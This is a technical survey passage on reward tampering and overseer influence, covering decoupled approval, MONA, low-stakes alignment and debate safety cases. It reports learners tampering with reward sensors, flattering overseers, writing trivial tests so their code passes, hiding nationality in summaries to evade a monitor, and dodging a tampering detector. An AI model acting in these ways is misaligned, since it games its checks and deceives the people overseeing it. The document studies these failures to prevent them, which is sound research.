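In one of their examples, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so it observes a reward of 1 there whatever the true reward is. Regret is how much less true reward the robot gets than a policy that knew the environment and its corruptions from the start. True reward is the standard here, as the chosen θ* is in frozen regret, except that possibly no one can calculate it.

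If every true reward function and every corruption function is possible, no learner can have low worst-case regret. The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image:

1. In the mirror environment, the true reward of each state is $1-\dot R(s)$, and the corruption function reverses the change, so the observed rewards are the same as before.
2. Every learner therefore behaves in the same way in both environments.
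3. Its true rewards in the two environments add up to 1 in each step. If it earns G over t steps in the original, it earns t − G in the mirror.
4. Let M and m be the highest and lowest totals that any policy could earn in the original. The highest total in the mirror is then t − m.
5. The learner's two regrets are M − G and (t − m) − (t − G), which add up to M − m. At least one of them is therefore at least half of M − m.

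Suppose the learner can choose freely at each step between a state worth 1 and a state worth 0. Then M − m equals t, and the learner's regret is at least t/2 in one of the two environments. In the worst case, the learner does no better than one that ignores the feedback and chooses at random.

Regret can stay high even when most feedback is accurate. Everitt and colleagues assumed that only a few states are corrupt, that high true rewards are common and that the learner can move freely between states. They still found environments in which regret per step approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The result covers learners that maximise observed reward and learners that treat observed reward as evidence and try to maximise true reward. Both fail because they observe a state's reward only while they are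 in that state, so they never get evidence against a corrupt state's high reading.

The proposed remedy is decoupled feedback, in which a learner in one state observes the reward of another. If at most q states corrupt the observations made from them, the learner can determine a state's true reward by observing it from more than 2q states and taking the majority reading. One observation from a state known to be safe is also enough. Regret per step then tends to zero if the learner can always get from any state to any other.

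A single overseer who never recovers from flattery doesn't meet that condition, because after the first flattering answer the learner can no longer check a rating against the overseer's original judgment. Five separate raters would give the learner a usable majority if it could influence at most two of them and the others agreed.

### Drawing a separate query

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) turned the idea into practical learning algorithms. Their feedback is approval, which expresses how much the overseer would like the learner to take an action, given its long-run consequences. The learner can therefore optimise one step at a time, favouring the action with the highest approval. This assumes that the overseer can foresee the consequences well enough to rank the actions correctly.

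If the overseer rated every proposed action before the learner carried it out, no action could affect its own rating, but the learner would have to wait for the overseer at every step. Decoupled approval removes the wait by drawing two actions independently from the learner's current policy. The learner carries out one, and the overseer rates the other, called the query. A counterfactual oracle relies on a similar separation, since it never learns from an answer that people have read.

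Write $\delta(s,k)$ for the overseer's true approval of query k in state s, $\pi_\theta$ for the learner's policy and θ, in this algorithm only, for the policy's parameters. The policy-gradient version, DA-PG, repeats these steps:

1. Observe the state s.
2. Draw an action a and a query k independently from $\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s)$.
3. Take action a, which leads to a new state s′, and receive the reported approval $\tilde d$ for k.
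4. Update the policy by $\theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)$, where α is the learning rate.

The update makes queries with high reported approval more likely. If k always equaled a, this would be the ordinary, coupled algorithm.

Uesato and colleagues assume that tampering adds the same offset to the reported approval of every query:

$$\tilde d=\delta(s,k)+c_{s'}$$

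The offset $c_{s'}$ may depend on the learner's action, because the action leads to $s'$, but not on what the overseer is rating. For example, a button that adds 10 points to the next score, whatever that score is for, satisfies the assumption.

Under it, the offset has no effect on the expected update. Since a and k are independent, the expectation separates into two parts:

$$\mathbb E\big[\tilde d\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\mathbb E\big[\delta(s,k)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]+\mathbb E[c_{s'}]\;\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]$$

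The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all the queries always add up to 1:

$$\mathbb E\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\big]=\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(k\mid s)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_k\pi_\theta(k\mid s)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

Only the true approval remains. The first step fails with coupled feedback because the offset depends on the action, which is also the query. The proof doesn't require the overseer to recognise tampering, which matters when designers can't list every form of it in advance.

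### Work and tampering

The simplest test case has two actions. Useful work has a true approval of 1. Tampering has a true approval of 0 but adds 10 to the reported approval in that round. A coupled learner receives 10 for tampering and 1 for work, so it learns to tamper.

If a decoupled learner tampers with probability p, the average bonus is 10p for either query. The average reported approval is then 1 + 10p for queries about work and 10p for queries about tampering, a difference of 1 for every value of p.

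The next table shows how this happens when p is one half. The last column is the reported approval times the gradient of the query's log probability, where positive numbers make tampering more likely.

| Action taken | Query | Reported approval | Push towards tampering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Work | 1 | −0.5 |
| Work | Tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Tampering | Work | 11 | −5.5 |
| Tampering | Tampering | 10 | +5 |

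A coupled learner encounters only the first and last rows, and its average push is +2.25. A decoupled learner is equally likely to encounter any of the four rows, so its average push is −0.25, which is in the right direction. But tampering still makes the individual pushes vary a lot, with a standard deviation of about 3.7, so it takes around 220 updates before the standard error of their average is as small as the average itself.

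The result changes if the bonus applies only to queries about tampering. This happens when the learner has talked the overseer into liking one particular trick. The average reported approval is then 1 for work and 10p for tampering, so tampering scores higher once p exceeds 0.1.

The updates also change p, so a learner that starts below 0.1 tampers less and less, while one that starts above 0.1 tampers more and more. A learner that starts by choosing between the two actions with equal probability is well above this threshold. A bonus of 100 would lower the threshold to 0.01.

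Uesato and colleagues call these actions self-aggrandizing and accept that they violate the theorem's assumption. They suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if such actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work.

### Why Q-learning needs a correction

The Q-learning version, DA-QL, keeps a running estimate of the approval for each action and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate. Independent draws aren't enough to protect it, because its policy changes during training. When the policy favours tampering, the learner both tampers and asks about tampering more often.

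Suppose that 90% of the learner's actions and queries are tampering in the first half of training, and 10% in the second half. In each half, the average reported approvals are:

| Half of training | Queries about work | Queries about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| First (90% tampering) | 10 | 9 |
| Second (10% tampering) | 2 | 1 |

Work scores 1 point higher than tampering in both halves of training. But nine tenths of the tampering queries come from the first half, when the bonus was common, and nine tenths of the work queries come from the second. Averaged over all of training, tampering queries therefore score 8.2 and work queries only 2.8.

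DA-QL therefore divides the learning rate by the probability of the query, a technique called importance sampling:

$$\alpha=\frac{\alpha_{\text{init}}}{M_t(s)\,\pi_K(k\mid s)}$$

Here $M_t(s)$ counts the visits to state $s$, and $\pi_K$ is the policy that chooses the queries. Rare queries now have proportionally larger effects, so both halves of training count equally for each action. The averages become 6 for work and 5 for tampering. DA-PG doesn't need this correction because its gradient already divides by the same probability, as the proof above shows.

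Uesato and colleagues ran the two-action problem 100 times from random starting estimates. With the correction, the estimates favoured useful work on more than 80% of steps in 98 runs, compared with 15 runs without the correction and none with coupled feedback. By the same measure, DA-PG succeeded in 95 runs and its coupled counterpart in none.

### A changed standard is not an offset

In the running example, the overseer's new standard doesn't add the same amount to every score. The table shows how much each output's loss changes when the overseer moves from standard S to another.

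| New standard | H | F | E | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L (lax) | +0.3 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 0 |
| I (informed) | +0.1 | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |
| B (hostile) | +0.8 | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 |

An offset that the theorem allows would put the same number in all four columns. A rater who became slightly more generous about everything would come close to this, but only while her scores stayed within the scale. If she took 0.3 off every loss, H's loss would fall from 0.2 to the minimum of 0 and F's from 0.6 to 0.3, so her preference for H would shrink from 0.4 to 0.3.

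A change of standard is therefore a query-dependent corruption, which the theorem excludes. Standard S favours honesty over flattery by 0.4, and L favours flattery by 0.5. If a fraction q of the feedback comes from L, the average advantage of honesty is 0.4(1 − q) − 0.5q, or 0.4 − 0.9q. The average feedback favours flattery once q exceeds 4/9, about 44%.

How much decoupling helps depends on how quickly the standard changes. In the running example, a change takes effect in the next round, so no output can affect its own score. A learner that optimises one step at a time therefore gains nothing by flattering, even if its feedback is coupled.

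Suppose instead that flattery makes the overseer lax immediately, but only for that round. With coupled feedback, flattery has a loss of 0 and honesty a loss of 0.2, so the learner flatters. With decoupled feedback, it learns to be honest if it starts with less than a 44% chance of flattering.

A permanent change removes most of that protection. Suppose the learner has a fixed 5% chance of flattering in each round. In 94% of runs, it flatters at least once by round 55, and every rating after the first flattering answer comes from the lax overseer. Over 100 rounds, the average feedback in those runs favours flattery. A real learner would flatter less often as it learned from the early ratings, but a single flattering answer would still make all later feedback lax.

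Decoupling also doesn't reward the learner for teaching the overseer. S prefers honesty to explanation by 0.2, and I has the opposite preference by the same amount, so the learner starts to favour explanation only if more than half of its feedback comes from an overseer who has already understood the point.

Text outputs raise a further difficulty. The theory assumes that asking about an action does not affect the overseer. That is reasonable if the query is a short description of a robot's movement, but to rate a persuasive answer the overseer has to read it. The query can change her standard just as the answer would, perhaps before she gives her rating. Having one group of people use the system and another rate the queries would protect the users' standards, but not the raters'.

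### The Unlock Door experiments

Uesato and colleagues tested their algorithms in REALab, a simulated three-dimensional world that stores the learner's feedback as the distance between two blocks. The learner can push the blocks or carry them away. In the Unlock Door task, small apples are worth 1 each. Standing on a sensor opens a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. An episode counts as tampering if the stored feedback ever differs from the true feedback by more than 10.

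The approver was a neural network that had already learned the value of each action from secure rewards. It gave no penalty for tampering.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Mean return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning, coupled approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning, decoupled, no correction | 19% | 10.2 |
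| Q-learning, decoupled, with correction | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient, coupled approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient, decoupled | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The last row shows how often a learner disturbs the blocks when it gains nothing by doing so. Decoupled policy gradients matched that rate.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came without decoupling. Coupled policy gradients reduced tampering from 78% to 18%, but unlike the standard learner, they optimised one step at a time and received feedback from an approver that had learned from the true rewards. The fall from 18% to 6% is better evidence for decoupling, because nothing else changed. The results average only two training runs. Except for standard learners, tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between runs, so that fall is probably real. Returns varied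 by up to 1, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

The coupled learners tampered when they came across a block on the way to an apple, but they didn't seek blocks out. Optimising one step at a time removes the incentive to create opportunities to tamper, but learners still have an incentive to use any they encounter.

Penalising detected tampering worked badly. The detector caught every case when tested on a separate standard learner, but a learner trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

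On a second task, Seek-Avoid, the approver had learned to penalise tampering, and every learner trained on approval tampered in at most 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling. Decoupling helped more in 1,000 randomly generated problems with 10 states and four actions each, where the corruptions were bigger than the rewards. Decoupled policy gradients reached 80% of the approver's return in all of these problems, while coupled ones did so in 35%.

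None of these experiments used human approvers. People may find decoupled approval harder to give, because they have to judge an action without seeing what it would have led to. Training also took about 100 million steps, far more than people could rate.

### Short horizons and clickbait

Whether optimising one step at a time is safe depends on what the score for that step includes. In the clickbait example from Carroll and colleagues, suppose (with invented numbers) that a reader who trusts a news service gives an ordinary article a reward of 1 and clickbait a reward of 2. After one piece of clickbait, the reader permanently loses trust and gives ordinary articles 0.2 and clickbait 0.5.

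A recommender that considers only the immediate reward earns 2 + 9 × 0.5 = 6.5 from clickbait over ten rounds, while ordinary articles would have earned 10. Planning two steps ahead is enough to delay the clickbait, since an ordinary article followed by clickbait earns 3 and two pieces of clickbait earn 2.5. The short-sighted recommender changes the reader for the worse and gains nothing from the change.

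Approval can correct this without a longer horizon if the editor foresees the loss of trust. She would then rate clickbait below ordinary news, and a learner that optimised her approval one step at a time would avoid it. Otherwise, she would approve the clickbait.

Carroll and colleagues also object to short horizons in general, because they make systems less capable and because it is often hard to tell whether a system is truly short-sighted. The experiments with population-based training support the second objection, since selection between short-sighted learners restored an incentive to invest in the future.

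### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed the combination into a training method for language models. The name stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. In state $s_i$ the learner chooses the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)$$

The first term is the immediate reward. The second is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the learner's prospects. Rewards from later steps don't enter the sum.

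MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a learner gets a high total reward through an unwanted strategy that needs at least two steps. Flattery in the running example is such a strategy, because it benefits the learner only after the first round. A MONA learner doesn't receive the later scores as a reward for the first answer, so the 0.4 difference under S is enough to make it choose honesty, however many rounds follow.

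Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by manipulating the approval for its current action, for example by making a rater think the action will turn out well.

One of their experiments closely matches the problem of an influenceable overseer, because the learner writes part of the standard used to score it. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task, then wrote code to pass them. Another language model rated the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the code's score depended on how many tests it passed. The researchers prompted Gemini to act as a bad programmer so that training had something to improve.

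Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, sometimes all with the same answer, and then to write code that passed them without solving the task. MONA used the same rewards but didn't credit the test-writing step with the code's score. Over ten training runs for each method, MONA had lower observed reward but better results on independent, high-quality tests. If the observed scores defined the losses, the MONA model would have higher policy regret, even though its code was better.

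In a second experiment, the model summarised loan applications and then decided on them from the summaries alone. By design, the correct decision always matched the applicant's nationality but matched their cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model hid the nationality in its choice of words and scored higher than it could have without that information. Changing only the nationality in an application greatly reduced this model's accuracy. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without nationality, and the same change didn't affect it.

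The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where the learner should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the learner can block the camera and push in a second box for another reward. Learners that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera, while fully short-sighted ones with accurate approval didn't. With noisy approval, the learner needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, closer to the horizons at which hacking appeared.

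MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, a model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer. Flattering a rater who already likes flattery is another single-step hack, so MONA would not help once the overseer in the running example had become lax.

### Approval that depends on outcomes

MONA's protection relies on the overseer judging a plan by whether it seems good, without using what happened when the learner carried it out. Farquhar and colleagues tested an alternative on the loan task, in which a frozen model made the decision from each summary and the result served as approval for the summary. The learner could no longer coordinate with its future self, but it could still influence the frozen model. The hack returned as the learner learned to write more positive or negative summaries depending on nationality.

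They describe a range of ways to produce approval, from the safest to the least safe:

| Source of the approval | Remaining problem |
|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how she would finish the task herself | The learner can use only plans that she could carry out |
| She predicts how useful the action will be if the learner continues | She must be able to see why the action helps |
| She relies on a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market | It may foresee a high reward without noticing that a hack causes it |
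| She finishes the task herself, in reality or a simulator, and uses the result | The learner's action may lead her to complete a hack unknowingly |
| The learner finishes the task in a simulator | It can use any hack that the simulator reproduces |
| The learner finishes the task in reality | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

Whether the learner in the running example flatters depends on the same choice. Suppose the overseer predicts the next 100 rounds and judges them by her present standard, as the agent itself does in current-reward-function optimisation. Constant flattery then has a loss of 60 and honesty a loss of 20, so she approves of honesty. If her approval is instead based on the sum of the scores she would actually go on to give, flattery totals 0.6 and honesty 20. Even a learner that looks only one step ahead would then flatter in round 1, because the approval already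 includes the benefit of changing her standard.

Safer approval also excludes good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of the Go-playing program AlphaGo, whose 37th move in a 2016 game against Lee Sedol looked like a mistake to experts but proved to be excellent. A MONA learner would have had difficulty finding it. Similarly, in the running example, an overseer who doesn't know she is mistaken would recognise the value of an explanation only after receiving it. In early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised developers to rely first on better monitoring for the systems of that time, and to keep MONA for more capable systems or for failures that developers couldn't tolerate even rarely.

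### Learned approval in Camera Dropbox

In the grid experiments, the approval came from the exact value function of a well-behaved policy, which real overseers don't have. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, replaced it with approval that a simple model had learned from examples. The comparison below includes neural-network results that the original team had released:

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
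|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the released data contain, but they aren't an independent replication because Heath didn't repeat the full training runs. The third row comes from a new run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work.

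The learner with learned approval never hacked, but it also failed to do the task in 88% of episodes. Heath warns that a learner that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the result doesn't show whether MONA constrained it or the approval was too weak to teach it anything. Most configurations were run only once. Longer training might produce competent behaviour or new hacking.

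The learned approval was the estimated probability of intended behaviour minus the estimated probability of hacking. Training it therefore required examples of hacks that someone had already identified, but the original method was designed for overseers who can't recognise a hack.

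## What a regret bound guarantees when outputs have lasting effects

In MONA, the overseer scores an output partly by its long-run consequences. If these scores are accurate and no single output can do much harm, a regret bound on the scores limits the total harm the learner can do. Christiano set out these conditions in 2021 and called the problem of aligning a learner under them "low-stakes alignment".

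### The low-stakes setting

A situation is low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behaviour counts, measured over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. When the system's inputs change, it may behave badly for a while, but developers keep training it on the new inputs, and it adapts before the damage accumulates. This works only if AI systems can't quickly corrupt the training process or seize resources from people.

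A low-stakes situation can still be dangerous. Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of days. It could still deteriorate in small steps if people didn't understand what the AI systems were doing. He starts with this setting because it separates the search for a good training objective from the problem of rare, catastrophic mistakes.

His formal definition uses three quantities:

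- $U_t(a)$ is the expected utility if the system outputs a in round t and is aligned in every later round.
- ρ is the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs in the same round.
- k, the latency, is the number of rounds that pass before a system trained on new data can make decisions.

The goal is for the learner's total utility to be within a constant times ρk√T of an aligned system's. Utility, written U, measures what the developers care about, which may differ from the overseer's scores. If the learner can change what people care about, the developers still have to decide which version of those people defines U.

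### Dividing the shortfall between outputs

Let $a_t$ be the learner's actual output in round $t$, and let $a^*_t$ be what an aligned system would output in that round, given everything the learner has done so far. A system aligned from the start would achieve $U_1(a^*_1)$, while the learner achieves $U_T(a_T)$, so the total shortfall is $U_1(a^*_1) - U_T(a_T)$.

By definition, $U_t(a_t)$ assumes that an aligned system takes over in round t + 1. It therefore equals the expected value of $U_{t+1}(a^*_{t+1})$, because both describe the same future. Over three rounds, the differences between the aligned output and the real one add up to

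$$\big[U_1(a^*_1)-U_1(a_1)\big]+\big[U_2(a^*_2)-U_2(a_2)\big]+\big[U_3(a^*_3)-U_3(a_3)\big]$$

In expectation, $U_2(a^*_2)$ cancels $U_1(a_1)$, and $U_3(a^*_3)$ cancels $U_2(a_2)$. Only the first and last terms remain. The same cancellation works for any number of rounds:

$$U_1(a^*_1)-U_T(a_T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[U_t(a^*_t)-U_t(a_t)\big]$$

Christiano defines the regret the other way round, as actual value minus aligned value, although the sum he derives has the sign shown here.

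The right-hand side sums one-round comparisons along the realised path, as external regret does. But each term includes every later consequence of the output, so the sum equals the true shortfall. Christiano's first kind of guarantee, which treats each scoring function as given, is therefore enough to bound that shortfall.

### Paying for influence at once

In the running example, suppose the developers judge answers by the initial standard S. Each round with a lax overseer adds 0.2 to their loss, perhaps because she also approves bad work elsewhere. The learner can only be honest or flatter the overseer, and an aligned system would always be honest.

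A flattering answer in round 1 is 0.4 worse than an honest one, and it leaves the overseer lax for 99 rounds, each of which adds 0.2. The regret from that single answer is 0.4 + 99 × 0.2 = 20.2. If three honest answers in a row could restore the overseer's original standard, an aligned successor would restore it by round 5, and the regret would be 0.4 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.

The table divides the shortfall of constant flattery between its outputs in both cases.

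| Round | Charge if the change is permanent | Charge if three honest answers reverse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.2 | 1.0 |
| Each of 2–97 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Each of 98–100 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Total | 59.8 | 59.8 |

The totals match because this learner never gives the honest answers that would repair the overseer. The possibility of repair reduces only the largest charge, from 20.2 to 1, but the regret bound is proportional to that charge, so the bound falls too.

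Unlike permanent corruption, a missed chance to teach the overseer can be corrected in the next round. Suppose the learner chooses between answering honestly and explaining, and each round with an informed overseer is worth an extra 0.1. An honest answer delays the explanation by one round, since an aligned successor could give it next. A learner that never explains falls short by 9.7 over 100 rounds, but the shortfall grows by only 0.1 at a time. A bound of this kind can therefore cover a long failure to teach more easily than a single act of permanent corruption.

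### Why the bound might hold

Christiano argues that developers could reach the target with stochastic gradient descent if they could calculate U exactly. This method repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters in the direction that seems to improve its score. Its regret is of order √T if the loss is convex in the parameters, meaning that the loss at the midpoint between two settings is never higher than the average of their losses.

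The losses of neural networks aren't convex, so the proof doesn't apply to them. Christiano expects a similar bound anyway. Where gradient descent fails to find the best parameters, it should limit aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method must also come with an explanation of why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, and a regret bound depends on roughly the same fact. He considers this argument a heuristic and says experiments could change his mind.

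The comparator also changes during training, because $a^*_t$ comes from an aligned version of whatever model the developers have at that point. Christiano thinks similar methods can handle this. He would also accept a bound against one highly capable aligned model from the end of training, though he expects that to be harder to obtain.

One commenter questioned the comparison with the best learnable model because people or another automated system might have done the work better. Developers might therefore want a bound against whatever aligned alternative they would otherwise have used. This objection seems right for deployment decisions, since a system can match the best model its training could find and still be worse than leaving the work to people.

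### The effect of lasting damage on the bound

Suppose a system makes a million decisions, each worth at most 1, with ρ = 1 and k = 100. Ignoring constants, the bound is 1 × 100 × √1,000,000 = 100,000, a tenth of the decisions' maximum total value. With 100 million decisions, the bound would be a hundredth of their maximum total value.

Now suppose that one early output can cause an irreparable loss of 0.01 on every later decision. Those losses can add up to about 10,000, so ρ rises to about 10,000 and the bound to a billion. Since the system cannot lose more than a million, the bound guarantees nothing. Running the system for longer doesn't help, because ρ grows in proportion to the number of decisions.

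Temporary damage can also cause this problem. If the damage lasts for m decisions, ρ is about 1 + 0.01m, and the bound falls below a million only if m is less than 900. An aligned successor would therefore have to repair the overseer within about a thousandth of the deployment.

Even a tighter bound would guarantee too little when the damage is permanent. With convex losses, developers could train 100 copies of the system and give each copy every hundredth decision, so that each copy receives feedback on one decision before making its next. The combined regret is of order ρ√(kT), which is 10,000 without lasting damage but still 100 million with it.

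ρ can also be large even when every step looks small. One reader of the definition imagines a catastrophe with 100 preconditions, none harmful alone. An aligned successor that took over after the 99th would not complete the set, so the definition may attribute no harm to the first 99 steps and all of it to the hundredth. Similarly, an overseer might recover from nine flattering answers but never from a tenth.

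Even a useful bound limits only total regret, so a bound of 100,000 allows the learner to fail completely on 100,000 decisions of its choosing. Arbital describes a predictor that forecasts trivial details better than any human could, which offsets its wrong answers to important questions and keeps its overall record as good as a human's. Christiano suggested comparing the predictor with a team that can consult it but uses ordinary human judgment on important decisions, though he called this approach unsatisfying. The low-stakes setting avoids the problem by assuming that no small set of decisions matters much.

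### The evaluator and the successor

Training requires an estimate of U for the learner's outputs. The estimate has to come from someone whom the learner has not influenced and who can predict how each output will influence other people. New ratings from an overseer whom the learner has already made lax would not help, just as they would not help with periodic refreezing.

*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) describes a way to measure something similar. Its method, AggreVaTe, runs the learner until a random moment, tries one action, and then has an expert finish the task. It scores the action by the cost from that point on. Developers could likewise hand a conversation to a trusted person after one of the learner's answers.

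This handover has to last as long as the effect it measures. If an output adds 0.01 to the loss on each of a million later decisions, following only the first thousand would reveal 10 of the total loss of 10,000. Christiano accepts that nobody can calculate U exactly, partly because some consequences take years to appear. The realistic goal is to do as well as an aligned system in expectation, given what people can know at the time.

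Scoring an action by how well an expert would do afterwards can also make a risky action look too safe. In Ross and Bagnell's example, a short road runs between cliffs and a longer road is safe. The expert can stay on the short road, but no policy the learner could learn can. Scores based on the expert's driving favour the short road, so the learner takes it and eventually falls. With an overseer, the risky action is a misleading answer that an expert could correct in one sentence but the learner could not. The sum of charges remains exact because it includes the later failures. But the bound compares the learner with the best learnable policy, and every learnable policy fails once it is on the short road.

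### Bounds on other scores

A regret bound based on the live overseer's scores guarantees little here. In the running example, constant flattery has no external or policy regret under those scores, yet it falls short by 59.8 in the developers' utility. Frozen and counterfactual scores do penalise flattery, but the penalty is 0.4 for a single flattering answer that reduces the developers' utility by 20.2.

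To turn a bound on immediate errors into one on total harm, developers need a limit on how much each error can cost later. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove such a result for a learner that imitates an expert. They use the same cancellation as Christiano, with the expert as the successor:

$$J(\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\varepsilon$$

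J is the total cost, π is the learner's policy, and π* is the expert's. The learner departs from the expert's choice with probability at most ε per step, averaged over the situations its own policy leads to. The constant u limits how much one departure can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards, so it has the same role as ρ.

If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small regardless of the task's length, T. Otherwise, u can grow with T. With 1,000 steps, a 1% error rate and costs of at most 1 per step, the extra cost is at most 10 when u = 1. When u = 1,000, the bound is 10,000, which is ten times the largest possible extra cost.

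A frozen evaluator could instead estimate U itself, including the effects on the live overseer. Its mistakes then limit the guarantee. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, suggest a bound of order

$$\rho k\sqrt{T}+\rho\varepsilon' T$$

for a system that still errs in a fraction ε′ of cases after training. The second term grows in proportion to T, so more training data of the same quality doesn't reduce the average loss it allows. With a million decisions and ε′ = 0.01, it adds 10,000 if ρ = 1 and 100 million if ρ = 10,000.

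### Learning when mistakes are permanent

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the same obstacle that Arora and colleagues found for policy regret. In this "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to lasting success, another leads to lasting failure, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. Plaut and colleagues also object to measures, such as external regret, that score the alternatives only in the states the agent reached.

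Their own measure compares the total rewards that the agent and a mentor would each obtain from the same starting state. If the mentor is aligned, the difference is the total shortfall in Christiano's sum. Their agent acts by itself in familiar situations and asks the mentor what to do before acting in unfamiliar ones. They prove that both the regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than T, even though some mistakes are permanent.

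The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state transfers to similar states. Its regret bound grows as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a state. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round after a million rounds is at most 0.03 with one dimension and 0.53 with ten. Describing a conversation with a person probably takes far more than ten dimensions. The bound also measures the agent's shortfall relative to the mentor, so if the overseer is the mentor and has become lax, an agent that copies her will flatter and still meet the bound.

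*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) treats each round's payoff as the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round and multiplies the payoffs. The product can be far lower than the average. If the chance of safety is 99.9% in each round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 1,000 rounds is only 37%. The paper shows that, in general, an algorithm must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. When the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary online setting, an algorithm can reduce both how often it asks for help and the risk of catastrophe.

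An agent with no mentor can decline to act when its inputs look unfamiliar. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) obtains sublinear regret this way if the inputs are independent draws from one fixed distribution. A learner whose answers change the overseer's later questions violates that condition.

### Does low stakes assume the problem away?

A commenter on Christiano's proposal suggested that the setting mostly removes the difficulties that arise when a system is part of the world it acts on. The setting excludes a system that edits its own reward or takes over training, but the commenter thought it might still include one that subtly changes its designers' preferences during training.

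Christiano replied that low stakes is an assumption about the task. In some real tasks, nobody may be able to tamper with the reward in time. Developers can't use the assumption as an excuse if their own algorithm creates high stakes. He conceded that U depends partly on the training procedure, which leaves some room to exploit the definition. The commenter came to agree that an assumption about the task is harder to abuse than an assumption about the system, such as that the system is "trying" to earn the true reward.

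The reply works better for a locked reward function than for a human overseer. An overseer's job includes reading the learner's outputs, so ordinary supervision can itself raise ρ. Another commenter similarly worried that assuming fixed low stakes might favour training methods that raise the stakes in practice. The same commenter pointed out that the training signal still has to be right in every new situation, even if the trained model can adapt gradually.

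A later reviewer considered low-stakes alignment mostly solved, though without anything close to a formal proof. Buhl and colleagues judged in 2025 that their own low-stakes argument was not strong with the techniques then available.

### Regret bounds in arguments for debate

Buhl and colleagues use Christiano's setting in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. The system in their case does AI research for the company that built it. Developers train it through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer, a human or simulated human judges them, and the winner earns the reward. This training continues during deployment.

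The research agent works in an offline datacentre for about 12 hours and produces a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre. The safety argument is that serious sabotage would require more bad actions than the agent's error rate allows in one session. When the stakes are high, two of the argument's four main claims fail: that continued training will keep the error rate low, and that a low error rate is enough.

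Developers still remember the papers they have read after the datacentre is reset. Buhl and colleagues recognise that misleading but technically true statements might add up to sabotage over a long period. They rely on a separate safety case to cover persuasion by a second copy that answers developers' questions directly. For high-stakes settings, they suggest debating several candidate actions before the system carries one out. This could stop some harmful outputs from reaching the people they would influence, but reading the candidates could still change the judge.

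*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, 2026) offers a protocol that might strengthen the claim that debate rewards correct answers. Under this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does, as long as the problem divides into subproblems in a sufficiently stable way. This improves the training incentive but doesn't reduce the harm that one wrong answer can cause.

Other work applies regret to the debaters. *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023) defines optimal play in debate through regret minimisation. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) adds the problem of learning how the judge decides. One debater proposes a yes-or-no answer, the other argues against it, and both see the verdict but never the true answer.

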